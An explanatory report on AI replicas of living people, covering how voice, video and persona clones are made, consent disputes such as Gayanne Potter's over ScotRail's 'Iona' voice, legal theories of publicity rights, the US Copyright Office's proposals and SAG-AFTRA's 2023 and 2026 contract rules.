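# Consent, control and detectability of AI replicas of living people

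## What is an AI replica of a living person, and how is one made?

An AI replica of a living person is a computer-generated imitation of that person's voice, face or way of answering questions. Impressionists, lookalikes and ghostwriters have long imitated people, but machine learning has made imitation cheap. It also no longer requires the person's cooperation, because the software can work from existing recordings or writings. Studios use replicas for dubbing, companies use them for narration and telephone lines, and criminals use them for fraud.

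The broadest term in contracts and statutes is *digital replica*, which means a realistic, computer-generated representation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance in something the person did not say or do. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the US actors' union to its members, defines the term more loosely, covering any digitally created replica of a performer's voice or likeness. "Identifiable" matters most in the fuller definition, because if nobody could tell whose voice or face it is, it is not a digital replica and different rules apply.

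### Voices, faces and personas

A *voice clone* is a digital replica of a person's voice, which a speech model produces from recordings of the speaker. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) report in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that a political consultant was behind the call and that a magician and hypnotist made the audio for $150. The magician used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that then offered cloning from $5 a month.

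Face and video replicas reproduce a person's appearance, and often their voice as well. Since April 2026, YouTube has let users make replicas of themselves. The user first records a "live selfie", which PetaPixel's *YouTube Shorts Now Lets Creators Clone Themselves in Videos* (2026) describes as a capture of face and voice from several angles while the user follows on-screen prompts. The user can then type a request for a video, and YouTube gives the example of one in which the user flies through the sky and talks about it. Clips last up to eight seconds, according to 9to5Google, and the feature builds on Google's Veo video models. Making a replica of oneself avoids most of the difficulty about consent.

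A *persona replica* is a language model set up to answer as a particular person would, with or without that person's voice or face. Grammarly, a writing assistant, launched one called "Expert Review" in August 2025. It offered AI-generated editing suggestions that purported to come from well-known writers. Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* lists Stephen King and Kara Swisher among the living ones. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* found that none of the people imitated appears to have given permission. The company withdrew the tool when faced with a class action begun by the journalist Julia Angwin.

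A voice clone speaks words that somebody typed, so a person chose the message, whereas a persona replica also generates the words.

### How software clones a voice

Most current tools do *zero-shot* cloning, in which the speech model imitates a speaker who was not in its training data, without further training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one such system at NetEase Youdao, a Chinese technology company, and describe it from end to end in *Confucius4-TTS*. It works in 14 languages.

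The process starts with a short recording of the person, the reference clip. One neural network converts the clip into a long sequence of acoustic features, with one set for each small slice of time. A second network pools the sequence into a single list of numbers, the *speaker embedding*, which has the same length however long the clip was. In Confucius4-TTS the list has 1,280 entries. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 192. Together, the numbers give the voice a position in a space where recordings of the same speaker should land close to one another, but no single number stands for pitch, accent or age.

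The networks learn this map from pairs of recordings of the same person. Wang and colleagues sorted about 500,000 hours of speech by speaker, then repeatedly gave the system two recordings of one person, the first as the reference and the second as the speech to reproduce. Because the two recordings contain different words, the embedding helps only to the extent that it captures what they share, which is mainly the sound of the voice.

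Next comes the new speech. The user types a text, and the model turns it into *speech tokens*, units drawn from a fixed inventory that mostly encode what is said. It predicts them one at a time, much as a chatbot predicts words. If *x* is the text, *e* the speaker embedding and *y*ᵢ the token at position *i*, the model estimates

p(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *e*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the text, the speaker and everything generated so far. The reference clip puts no limit on the text. It can be a sentence that the speaker never uttered, or one in a language that the speaker does not know.

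The last stage turns tokens into sound. In Confucius4-TTS, another network first produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. It starts with random noise and refines it in 25 steps, guided by the tokens, another embedding of the speaker and the spectrogram of the reference clip. In training, the network is given mixtures of the form (1 − *t*) · noise + *t* · speech, with *t* between 0 and 1, and learns which way to move from the noise towards the speech. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. Other systems save time by skipping the spectrogram and decoding tokens straight into audio. The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba did this in one version of its model, and its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) gives a delay of 97 milliseconds before the first sound.

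Cloning no longer requires a data centre. ZONOS3-Mini works in real time on a laptop or a smartphone. Its maker, the US company Zyphra, has published the model for anyone to download, and Alibaba and NetEase Youdao have done the same with their models. Someone who runs a downloaded copy does not need an account with a cloning company and so does not go through its checks.

The developers' scores make it hard to judge how closely a voice clone resembles the person, because they mainly measure how closely it matches a recording. Clark and colleagues used software that rates the similarity of two voices on a scale up to 100. Across 55 sets of recordings, the clone scored 81.2 on average against the reference clip, while a genuine second recording of the same speaker scored 73.8. The clone imitates that particular clip, whereas a person sounds different from one day and one microphone to the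 next. The developers had also used the same scoring software to tune the model.

### How much audio a clone needs

AI models need very little recorded speech to copy a person's voice. By the makers' own figures, a voicemail greeting would be long enough for any of three recent models. Mistral's *Text to Speech* gives a minimum of two to three seconds for the French company's Voxtral model, and the Qwen Team gives three seconds for its own. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) asks for a clip of five to 60 seconds, along with a recorded statement of consent from the speaker.

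Those are the amounts the tools accept, but a good clone may need more. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* sets a minimum of ten seconds but recommends one to two minutes, and warns that more than three minutes adds little and can even make the clone worse. Recording quality matters more than length because the model copies whatever is in the clip, including breathing, mouth clicks and background noise. The company has seen excellent clones from 30 seconds of audio and poorer ones from ten minutes. Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from only two recorded prompts each.

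ElevenLabs also sells a slower method, *fine-tuning*, in which the company continues to train the model on one person's recordings. This changes the model's internal parameters. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* explains that in instant cloning, the recording only steers the model while it generates speech, without changing it. This difference matters for consent. Fine-tuning needs 30 minutes to three hours of good audio and usually takes three to six hours, but the clone handles emotion and styles of speech that differ from the sample better. An instant clone of someone narrating calmly may stop sounding like that person when the script calls for anger.

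### Faces on video, and personas from text

Software puts a person's face into a video in one of two ways. Face transfer, or face-swapping, starts with footage of somebody else. For each frame, a network separates the face's angle, expression and mouth shape from the person's identity, then redraws the frame with the target's features in the same position and expression, so the movements are still those of the person filmed. Full generation involves no performer. A video model starts with noise, as in the spectrogram stage of voice cloning, and refines it into frames that fit both a written description and reference images of the person. YouTube's avatars are made this way.

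Video and voice are also increasingly generated together, but models that do this have offered no control over whose voice they produce. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a way to add that control with a small addition to the network, a fairly short round of extra training and a brief reference recording. In a test with 30 speakers and 674 speaker-text pairs, the adapted model matched the target voices more closely than five dedicated cloning systems did on each of three software measures of similarity.

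A persona replica takes less engineering than either. The builder picks a general-purpose language model, collects material about the person, such as articles, letters or the transcript of a long interview, and instructs the model to answer as that person would. A modest amount of material fits into the prompt, the text the model receives ahead of the user's question. With a large archive, the builder can have software find the passages relevant to each question and give the model only those, or can fine-tune the model on the archive so that it picks up the person's style. For a famous author, the name alone may be enough, because the model's training data already contained a good deal by and about that author. None of these methods guarantees that the answers match what the person would really say.

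### Replicas and synthetic performers

Unlike a replica, a *synthetic performer* is an AI-generated performer whom nobody would recognise as a specific real person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, a young "actress" whom the Dutch comedian and technologist Eline Van der Velden created with AI. Smith (2025), in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood*, reported that Hollywood reacted angrily when talent agents showed interest in signing the character. In July 2026 Van der Velden's studio, Particle 6, announced a leading role for Norwood in *Misaligned*, a feature film that it will produce almost entirely with AI, according to Oman Observer's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026).

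Contracts and law use recognisability to distinguish replicas of real performers from synthetic performers. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out how SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement with the film and television studios defines a "Synthetic". It is a digital asset that fills a role for which the producer hired no human, gives the clear impression of being a human performer, is not voiced by a human and is not recognisable as any identifiable performer. A New York law that requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers uses a similar test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 9 June 2026.

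Both definitions depend on what the audience sees, not on what went into the model. Part of SAG-AFTRA's complaint about Norwood, as reported in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *AI Actors Enter Hollywood*, was that developers train such characters on real performers without consent or payment. If an actor's work helped shape Norwood but nobody can recognize the actor's face in the result, Norwood is a synthetic performer and not a digital replica of that actor. Any claim the actor has must rest on the use of the work in training.

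### Recording, training, generating, publishing

That actor's position shows why the phrase "consent to a replica" is too imprecise. Making a replica and putting it in front of an audience involves four acts, often carried out by different parties and years apart: recording or scanning the person, training a model on the material, using a model to generate new speech or pictures, and publishing the result. Permission for one act does not in itself amount to permission for the next, though a broadly worded contract may cover all four.

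Not every replica involves all four. Instant cloning involves no training on the person's voice, so a clause that forbids only "training" might not cover it. A separate scan is no longer necessary, since studios can build a replica from the footage they shot for the film. The 2026 actors' agreement extends its protections to these replicas.

The case of Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, shows that years can pass between recording a person and using the replica. In 2021 Potter made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that sells text-to-speech voices. According to BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*, she understood from what the company told her that the recordings would be used for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later a friend sent her a link to the company's website, where she heard a voice called "Iona" that she was certain was her own, presented with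 an AI-generated picture of a red-haired woman in a Scottish glen. In May 2025 the train operator ScotRail began using Iona for onboard announcements, which Potter learned from a news story.

She agreed to the recording. Brady reported in *'AI stole my voice'*, for the radio station LBC, that she signed what she calls standard terms, which gave ReadSpeaker the rights to the recordings.

Whether Potter consented to training is less clear than the headlines suggested. She understood that the work would help visually impaired readers in cases "where text needed spoken out" and no voiceover was possible, which would be hard to do without some kind of synthetic voice. So she seems to have accepted a model of her voice for that narrow purpose. She argues that AI in its present form did not exist in 2021, and that she could not have consented to it.

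Potter has almost no say over what is generated with Iona. Anyone with access to it can type a sentence and have it spoken, and Potter neither sees nor approves the text. However, her lawyer, Mathilde Pavis, told Brady that the contract rules out pornographic uses.

Potter says that she did not give ScotRail permission for publication, and that her agent still has messages from 2021 in which ReadSpeaker promised not to sell her data to third parties. ReadSpeaker says that it has a contract with her about the use of her voice and has dealt with her concerns several times through her lawyers. Both sides accept that she signed something, but they disagree about how many of the later acts it covers.

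ScotRail at first told Potter to take the matter up with ReadSpeaker, but agreed to replace the voice after the dispute reached ministers and the Scottish Parliament (BBC News, *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*). In December 2025 it launched another AI voice, based on that of a ScotRail employee, Vannessa Sloan (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). Changing the announcer stops one customer from publishing the old voice, but it doesn't alter the model ReadSpeaker trained or restrict what other customers might generate with it.

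## Who should control a person's voice and likeness?

Potter and ReadSpeaker disagree about what her contract covers. Their dispute raises the broader question of how much control over a voice anyone should be able to sign away. Most people who write about replicas agree that the person replicated should have some say, but they have quite different kinds of right in mind. The kind of right affects whether a company can buy it, whether the person can later change her mind, and when a satirist or documentary maker can use a replica without asking.

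Suppose a company offers a 20-year-old actor with no agent and very few credits $10,000 for permanent rights to her voice. The company could clone her voice, use the clone in anything and sell the rights to someone else. She needs the money and wants to say yes.

### Property, or part of the person

If a voice is property, its owner can sell it. Universal Music Group argued for this view in comments quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024). The company wanted people to be able to assign or license the right over their replicas, in whole or in part, like other intellectual property, so that somebody else can enforce it. This practical argument is fairly good, because a 20-year-old can't pursue every website that copies her voice, while a record label employs lawyers to do that. The International Trademark Association also wanted the right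 to be "freely transferable".

*Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) reports that Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, wants existing principles of copyright and licensing to extend to AI replicas. Supporting licensing doesn't commit anyone to supporting the outright sale of a voice or likeness, and much of the dispute is about the difference between the two.

In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012), the US law professor Jennifer Rothman argued that nobody should be able to buy another person's right of publicity, which is the right under many states' laws to control commercial use of one's name, image, voice or likeness. She thinks this right is so close to liberty, free speech and freedom of association that, like them, it should not be transferable. Whoever controls how a person appears in public can make that person seem to support things, and can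 stop them from showing support they really feel. In one of her examples, a company that owned the actor James Franco's publicity rights could stop him from praising Greek yogurt and use his face to promote an oil company he objected to.

In *Copyrighting People*, Rothman (2025) would allow licences where the person keeps "ongoing control", which means knowing the specific context of a use and approving it. The company could then ask the young actor to approve a clone of her voice for a particular radio play, but it could not buy the right to use her voice for everything. She would probably get less than $10,000 upfront.

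### Why transfer is the central dispute

If people can sell the right to control their voice and likeness, someone else may end up owning it. Rothman calls the person being depicted or imitated the *identity-holder* and the owner of the right the *publicity-holder*. A publicity-holder could put an actor's clone in an advertisement that she finds repugnant. It could also stop her from using her own voice commercially, which is less obvious and probably worse.

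In *Copyrighting People*, first given as a lecture in November 2024, Rothman imagines a record label that demands replica rights from the next Taylor Swift as a condition of her first contract. The label could release songs she never sang and put her hologram on stage. It might even block her own new recordings for being too similar to the replica it owned. So far this is mostly a fear. In 2012 Rothman acknowledged that people had rarely sued the buyers of their publicity rights. She also noted that the US college sports association, which claimed perpetual rights to its athletes' names and likenesses, had not tried to stop them from using their own identities. But buyers can do much more with a voice now, because a clone lets them create new performances as well as replay and edit recordings.

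Defenders of transfer say it helps performers earn money. Rothman disputes this by pointing to the history of the right, which lawyers usually trace to a 1953 ruling about baseball cards. Some players had promised one chewing gum company exclusive use of their pictures, then given permission to a rival. The court let the first company sue the rival, reasoning that players could make no money from their pictures unless they could grant exclusive rights. Yet the players were already earning money from endorsements. In her reading, the new right mainly helped the company, including against the players.

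Property can also change hands against its owner's will. A civil court found O.J. Simpson liable for Ronald Goldman's death, and Goldman's relatives later asked a judge to give them Simpson's right of publicity towards an unpaid judgment of $33.5 million. The judge refused and compared such a transfer to involuntary servitude, although the family did obtain the copyright in Simpson's book. If voices were ordinary property, our actor could lose hers in a bankruptcy or have to divide it in a divorce, even if she had turned down every offer.

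One objection to banning people from selling the rights to their voice and likeness is that it takes a choice away from them. Lemley (2019), in *Privacy, Property, and Publicity*, a review of Rothman's book on the subject, agrees that selling one's identity outright is "probably a bad idea". But he points out that celebrities may well want exclusive deals, which presumably pay more, and finds it "a bit paternalistic" to forbid these in the name of autonomy. Rothman replies, in an interview with Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, that the law already stops people from selling their votes or selling themselves into slavery, however much they are offered.

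That answer is weaker than it sounds, because few people doubt that the law may forbid some sales. They disagree about whether a voice is more like a vote or the copyright in a novel, and Rothman herself grants that real enslavement is a far greater harm than losing control of a public image. The actor's age provides a better argument. At 20, she would be selling every future performance before her career has started, at a price that reflects how little anyone knows about that career. Neither she nor the company can estimate what she is giving up, but the company can spread the risk over hundreds of actors.

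Permanent sale may also make poor commercial sense. Rothman points out that someone who no longer owns her publicity rights has less reason to protect their value, and the new owner can do little about it. She cites Tiger Woods, whose personal scandals led many companies to drop him from their advertising.

### The Copyright Office's compromise

In July 2024, the Copyright Office chose between these positions when it recommended a federal law on digital replicas that would let people license their rights but not assign them outright. The Office used "assignment" to mean an outright sale of all rights, after which the buyer controls their use. A licence is a contractual permission that can be limited in time and purpose. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, but relatively few on transfer, so it also drew on testimony to Congress.

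The Office recognised that licences let people earn money from their voices and faces, and let others make films and products. But it saw replica rights as "a hybrid of privacy interests and a form of property", and in US law people can waive or license their privacy rights but can almost never assign them. It also worried that performers could lose control for decades because of a decision early in their careers. It therefore suggested limiting licences to five or ten years, unless a union had negotiated them. Authors Alliance, a writers' organisation, also supported limits on transfer, arguing that companies may persuade people to sign unfavourable long-term deals.

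Under this plan, our actor could license her voice until she was 30, but she could not sell it permanently. At 30 she could negotiate again, when her name might be worth much more.

But a ban on assignment achieves little by itself, because an exclusive licence to use a voice for any purpose is almost the same as a sale while it lasts. The time limit also has a gap, since the Office would let a company keep distributing whatever it made during the term. That is reasonable for a film, which other people also worked on and paid for. In *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Rothman objects to a similar allowance in the main federal bill because it makes the limit "less meaningful". Cloning makes the problem worse. A singer can record only so many songs in ten years, but a company with a clone of her voice could generate thousands in the last week of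 the licence and release them over the following decades.

### Recordings as personal data

Data protection law applies to information about people, whether or not it has commercial value. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, and a company needs a legal ground for processing it. If that ground is consent, the person can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. These rules apply whether or not the person is famous. The Internet Archive, a digital library, argued similarly in its comments to the Copyright Office that it was unfair to let celebrities control how others collect and process their images while leaving the general public without protection.

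Under this approach, our actor could take the $10,000 and later withdraw her consent. A buyer who knew that would offer less, or would try to rely on the contract rather than her consent as its legal ground. Withdrawal also does not make earlier processing unlawful, so no one would have to treat finished recordings as though she had never agreed to them.

### Bargaining together

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA treats replicas largely as a matter of working conditions. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told Congress that licences need safeguards and offered those the union won in 2023 as "model provisions". One reason to bargain collectively is that an actor who refuses a replica clause alone may lose the part, whereas the studio has to negotiate if every actor refuses.

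A second reason is that a replica can harm people it doesn't depict, which theories about the individual cannot easily accommodate. Curren (2024), in *Digital Replicas*, describes the fear behind the 2023 actors' strike that the technology could make actors' jobs obsolete, although she would respond by widening the right of publicity. Rothman gave Popp the example of Tom Hanks, whom a studio can make look decades younger instead of hiring a younger actor. Hanks has agreed and been paid, so nobody has violated his rights, but the younger actor has still lost a job. Similarly, if our 20-year-old sells her voice cheaply, every other voice actor has to compete with the clone.

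The Regulatory Review essay points out that collective agreements do little for people who aren't in the union, people who signed away their rights before joining, or members who work for companies outside the agreement. Young performers are likely to be in one of these positions, and they also have the least power to bargain alone.

### The free speech objection

A right to control one's likeness is also a right to stop others from showing it. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024 that a law on replicas would regulate the content of speech. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law. The association's examples of such speech included documentaries that use replicas to re-create events for which no footage exists, and late-night comedy that uses them to make fun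 of politicians.

Lemley thinks that basing the right on dignity makes this conflict worse. A satirical sketch of a politician or an unflattering biography may well injure its subject's dignity, but he writes that "often we want those harms to occur". He mentions neo-Nazis identified from pictures of a march and police officers filmed by bystanders while killing people. These people would like more control over their images, and the public has good reason to refuse it. Lemley would prefer a narrower right modeled on trademark law, which protects against deception. National Public Radio, the US broadcaster, proposed an even narrower rule to the Copyright Office, under which only someone who intends to deceive the audience would be liable.

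Someone who holds this view could let our actor's sale stand and object only if listeners believed she had really spoken the lines or endorsed the product. (Lemley himself would make such sales harder, for other reasons.) Her permission would not settle the matter, because a replica she approved can still fool the public. In *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*, Ginsburg and Austin (2025) point to this tension among the aims of the NO FAKES bill, whose supporters want to prevent deception and give individuals control without discouraging innovation in AI.

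The Copyright Office objected to two ways of narrowing the right. Requiring intent to deceive would leave out people who use a replica to harass someone, or who profit from a singer's voice without pretending that the singer took part. A general exemption for "expressive works" would cover many of the uses that prompted calls for a law, such as "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with cloned vocals of Drake and The Weeknd that drew more than 15 million views on social media. It might also cover the clone of Biden's voice in New Hampshire, which was political speech.

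The Office proposed two limits instead. The right would cover only replicas that people find hard to distinguish from the real person, which leaves out caricatures, catchphrases and most impressions. For the rest, courts would weigh each use, considering factors such as its purpose, whether the maker labelled it, whether it was deliberately deceptive and how much harm it did. This is more flexible than a list of exemptions, but less predictable. As the Motion Picture Association argued, filmmakers want to know what the law allows before they spend the money, and under a balancing test they may find out only when a court rules. Cautious studios would therefore drop scenes whose legality was unclear.

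C-IP2, an intellectual property centre at George Mason University, has published a suggestion that falls between the two. It would keep a list of exceptions, such as satire, commentary and news, but apply them only where the audience is not misled. This works well for satire because the joke usually depends on the audience knowing that the person never said it. A documentary re-creation is harder because the director wants it to look real, but a caption could solve most of the problem. Some supporters of a federal right would narrow its scope instead. In *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026), ITIF backs protection for everyone but wants a tighter definition of a digital replica, so that the law doesn't catch game developers by accident.

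Even a well-drafted exception may not help much if platforms remove material as soon as somebody complains. EFF, a digital rights group, calls this a "hecklers' veto". Rothman shares the concern, although she wants strong rights for the people depicted. She told Popp that a politician or police officer could get a genuine recording taken down by claiming it was fake.

### People who sound like someone famous

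The theories give different results when someone imitates a person without copying a recording. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ford's advertising agency hired a backup singer to imitate Bette Midler in a 1980s commercial, and that a jury later awarded Midler $400,000. The agency didn't need a recording of Midler to make the advertisement, so a right over personal data would probably not have helped her. A right against deception would have helped if listeners thought she was singing. Under a property or dignity theory, she might have had a claim even if the advertisement had named the other singer.

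Extending a star's right to every similar voice is worrying because people who naturally sound like the star would need permission to work with their own voices. An AI-generated voice can also happen to match a stranger's, which the advocacy group Public Knowledge calls the "digital doppelganger" problem.

The Copyright Office would hold a distributor liable only if it actually knows that the material is a replica of a particular real person and that the person has not authorised it. This protects distributors when a voice or likeness matches a real person's by accident. It should also protect an actor who clones her own voice and happens to sound like somebody famous, provided that she does not present the clone as the star. But it gives companies a reason to avoid finding out whose voice they have. The Office accepted that risk because a stricter test, based on what the distributor should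 have known, could make ordinary users liable for sharing a clip without realising what it is.

### Employees and children

An employee can find it hard to refuse a manager who asks to clone her voice. ScotRail's current announcer is a clone of a staff member's voice, and whatever the terms in that case, other employers will have the same idea. The Copyright Office gave employment contracts as an example of unequal bargaining power, and European data protection authorities have long doubted that workers can consent freely to an employer's requests. An employer can reduce the pressure by keeping the voice licence separate from the job, with its own payment and end date. Otherwise the company could keep using the clone to answer its telephones for years after the employee resigns.

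Parents sign licences for their children, who may have to live with the result as adults. Rothman cites the actor Brooke Shields, who had to get permission to reproduce photographs of herself as a child in her own autobiography. More recently, Rothman has worried about school athletes, whom agents now approach as early as middle school with what seems to their parents like a lot of money. The objection about paternalism has little force here, because the child bound by the contract never chose it. Commenters suggested to the Copyright Office that licences should expire when the child turns 18, that a court should review the contract, and that a trust should hold the income. The Office agreed that such safeguards were advisable.

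### Consent to uses that nobody can foresee

Potter objected that AI in its present form did not exist when she signed. The same objection applies to most long-term contracts about replicas, because the technology and the market change faster than the terms. The Copyright Office wants people to grant licences with "adequate knowledge and full disclosure of the intended uses". Contracts and bills often try to secure this by requiring a *reasonably specific description* of what the licensee will do, but they don't define how much detail is enough.

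In The Regulatory Review, Rothman asks whether a contract allowing use "in audio-visual works" or in promotions for a brand of soda would pass the test. She thinks neither should, because a company could use such terms to put a person in pornography and truthfully say that the person had signed. Rothman would have the contract describe each use, and a company that can't yet describe a use would have to return for approval once it can. She also wants consent to come directly from the person, since the bill would let an "authorized representative" license a replica without that person's knowledge.

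Having a lawyer is another common safeguard, and Rothman suggests requiring one. But she noted in *Copyrighting People* that lawyers do little for people with limited bargaining power. Our actor might still sign the contract to get the $10,000, even after her lawyer explained how bad it was.

A person can approve each use of her replica in a film, where it may speak a few dozen lines. Software for a railway or telephone service may generate thousands of sentences a day in her voice, so she can approve only the kind of use and a list of exclusions. Since she can't predict those sentences, her consent means more if she can inspect what the system has generated and stop it when it goes beyond what she expected. Potter says she can do neither with Iona.

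### Changing one's mind

Someone who regrets agreeing to a replica might ask the company to stop generating new material, delete the model, or withdraw what it has already published. Stopping new material costs the company some expected income. Deleting the model costs more if the company paid to train it, but affects few other people. Withdrawing a finished film would suppress the work of everyone else who made it, including actors who did nothing wrong.

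The Copyright Office distinguished between new and existing material when it considered what should happen after a licence expires. A record label would have to stop making recordings with a singer's replica but could keep selling the old ones. The same distinction would be a sensible starting point when a person withdraws consent early, but it would need a safeguard against stockpiling, such as letting the company keep distributing only what it had released before the withdrawal.

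Early withdrawal also raises the question of who pays for it. Rothman observed in 2012 that people who have not assigned their rights can leave a company that manages their image, though they sometimes owe damages for breach of contract. That is better than having no way out, but if the damages were large, only successful performers could afford to leave. If leaving were free, companies would pay much less at the start, and a young actor who needs rent money might reasonably prefer a larger initial payment to free withdrawal. A notice period and partial repayment of the fee would divide the cost between the actor and the company, and would give a business that had built its telephone system around her voice time to find another.

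Intimate material needs a stricter rule, because each new viewing can repeat the harm. Rothman argues in The Regulatory Review that only the person depicted should be able to consent to its distribution, and that this consent should be specific. If that person later withdraws consent, the case for taking down existing copies is much stronger than for a radio play.

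## What do union agreements require before a performer is replicated?

US film and television actors won detailed rules on replicas in 2023, after a strike that lasted nearly four months. The rules are in the *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* between the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. A new agreement took effect in July 2026, but it mostly adds to the 2023 rules and closes gaps in them. Together, the two agreements address several problems that worried the Copyright Office, such as vague permissions and rights that last forever, but only for actors who work under the contract.

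### Consent to a scan, and consent to its use

The 2023 agreement has different rules for actors the producer has hired and actors it has not. A producer makes an *employment-based digital replica* during an actor's job, with the actor's physical participation, to show the actor in something they did not perform. An *independently created digital replica* is a recognisable likeness of an actor the producer has not hired for that film. The actor may own the replica and license it, or someone may have built it from old footage.

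A producer who wants to scan an actor must give at least 48 hours' notice, or give notice at the time of hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The actor must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract. Time spent on the scan counts as work. If the actor comes in only for the scan, the producer normally owes a full day's pay.

Even after an actor agrees to a scan, the producer needs consent to put the replica in new scenes of the same film, although the actor can give it in the original contract. To use the replica in a different film, the producer must negotiate separately and can't ask for consent when it first hires the actor. That rule would help young actors who might otherwise sign away their replicas for every later film to get a first job. The exception is a planned series, such as a trilogy, where the producer can get consent for the later films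 at the start. It must describe how it will use the replica in each one, and a living actor's consent counts only if the producer also hires that actor for the later film.

SAG-AFTRA told members in 2024 that the employer legally owns everything made during the job, including any replica, but can't use a replica on another project without getting the actor's consent and, in most cases, paying the actor more. Actors therefore have much of the control Rothman wants for them, even though they don't own the replica.

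A producer may still decline to hire anyone who won't consent to a replica, as SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members. The union argues that producers were already making scans a condition of employment, only less openly, and that actors now find out before they take the job instead of on set. The improvement is real but modest, because an actor with few credits will probably just sign, while a star can use the notice to negotiate.

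### How specific is "reasonably specific"?

When a producer needs consent to use a replica, it must give the actor a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The union agreement does not define this phrase. The same test applies to independently created replicas and to digital changes to a performance the actor has already recorded. California has since written a similar test into its contract law.

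A contract that allows a replica to speak the dialogue in scenes 41 and 42 of an attached script would surely be specific enough. Permission to use the replica "as the story requires" should not be, because the actor learns nothing from it beyond the name of the film. Many real clauses will probably fall between these. For example, if a clause permits "additional dialogue consistent with the character", the actor knows what sort of person she will seem to be but not what she will say. A producer could reasonably argue that films change in the edit and that nobody can list every line in advance.

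An arbitrator would have to decide the dispute, and could award only money. If a producer used a vague clause to put an actor in a scene she found degrading, the arbitrator could order the producer to pay damages but not to cut the scene. Damages are a poor remedy for an actor who would have refused the scene at any price.

Some uses need no consent. Producers may make routine changes after filming, such as removing noise or correcting the timing. They may also adapt a film for a particular market, and SAG-AFTRA and the studios give the example of replacing dialogue about an air crash in the version for airlines. The replica rules also do not cover stunts too dangerous for any human or scenes where nobody could recognise the performer, such as those with a masked character.

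The contract also exempts independently created replicas when the First Amendment protects their use, including in satire, docudramas and biographical works, so the film studios won their free speech argument. Its definition of these replicas covers only those that play a character, not replicas of actors appearing as themselves.

### What a replica earns

If a replica performs scenes the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer estimates how many days the actor would have needed and pays the actor's daily rate for those days. The actor also receives residuals (further payments when a film or programme is shown again or sold to a new market) on the same basis as for work in person.

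The producer owes no extra payment if the actor's existing fee would have covered the additional days, or for altering a scene the actor performed, such as by moving her from the front seat of a car to the back. Actors on large flat fees under Schedule F of the contract also get no extra payment.

For example, according to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 agreement lets the producer of a half-hour series hire a guest actor for up to six days at a minimum of $12,889 an episode, before annual increases. Suppose she works four days on set and her replica appears in other scenes. If she would have needed two days to film those scenes, the total is six days and she earns nothing extra. If she would have needed four, the total is eight, two more than her fee covers. Taking a sixth of the fee, about $2,148, as her daily rate, the producer owes her another $4,296, and she earns $17,185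 for four days on set.

The producer must estimate in good faith, using objective criteria, how many days the scenes would have taken. Estimating three days instead of four saves the producer $2,148, and the actor can't easily prove the estimate wrong because nobody filmed the scenes.

Paying by the day removes much of the incentive to use a replica just to avoid wages. A producer could still save on travel, sets and crew, and may not need to wait for a busy actor.

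### What changed in July 2026

SAG-AFTRA members ratified the new agreement on 4 June 2026, and it runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The talent agents' summary dates from 11 May, when the deal was still tentative, so the contract may settle points that the summary leaves open.

The 2023 definitions didn't cover a replica built from ordinary footage of an actor the studio had hired, without a scan. A replica counted as employment-based only if the actor had physically taken part in making it, and as independently created only if the producer hadn't hired the actor for the film. The new agreement treats "no scan" replicas as employment-based, so the rules on consent and pay apply to them.

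The negotiators also clarified the word "scripted". Since 2023, producers have not needed consent if a performance remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". A studio could have argued that this included lines written after the actor had finished the scene. Now only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene counts. If an actor films a scene in which her character denies knowing a murdered man, and the writers decide after filming that the character should confess, the producer needs the actor's consent to make her replica confess. Smaller changes are harder to classify, because the 2023 agreement also lets producers make "an adjustment in dialogue or narration" without consent and sets no limit on its size.

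For an independently created replica, producers must now pay at least the minimum rate for a day performer, as well as residuals if a human giving the same performance would have earned them. They already needed consent and had to make pension and health contributions, but the fee was open to negotiation. It is less clear whether one day's pay could buy a replica that appears throughout a film. An actor with a good agent would presumably demand much more, so the minimum mainly exists for actors who can't negotiate a higher fee.

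Under the 2023 agreement, a producer could use an actor's replica to dub her into another language without asking her. Producers will need consent for this in films and programmes that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. Because the rule depends on when filming begins, a studio could start shooting a film in June 2027 and dub it with her replica in 2029 without her consent.

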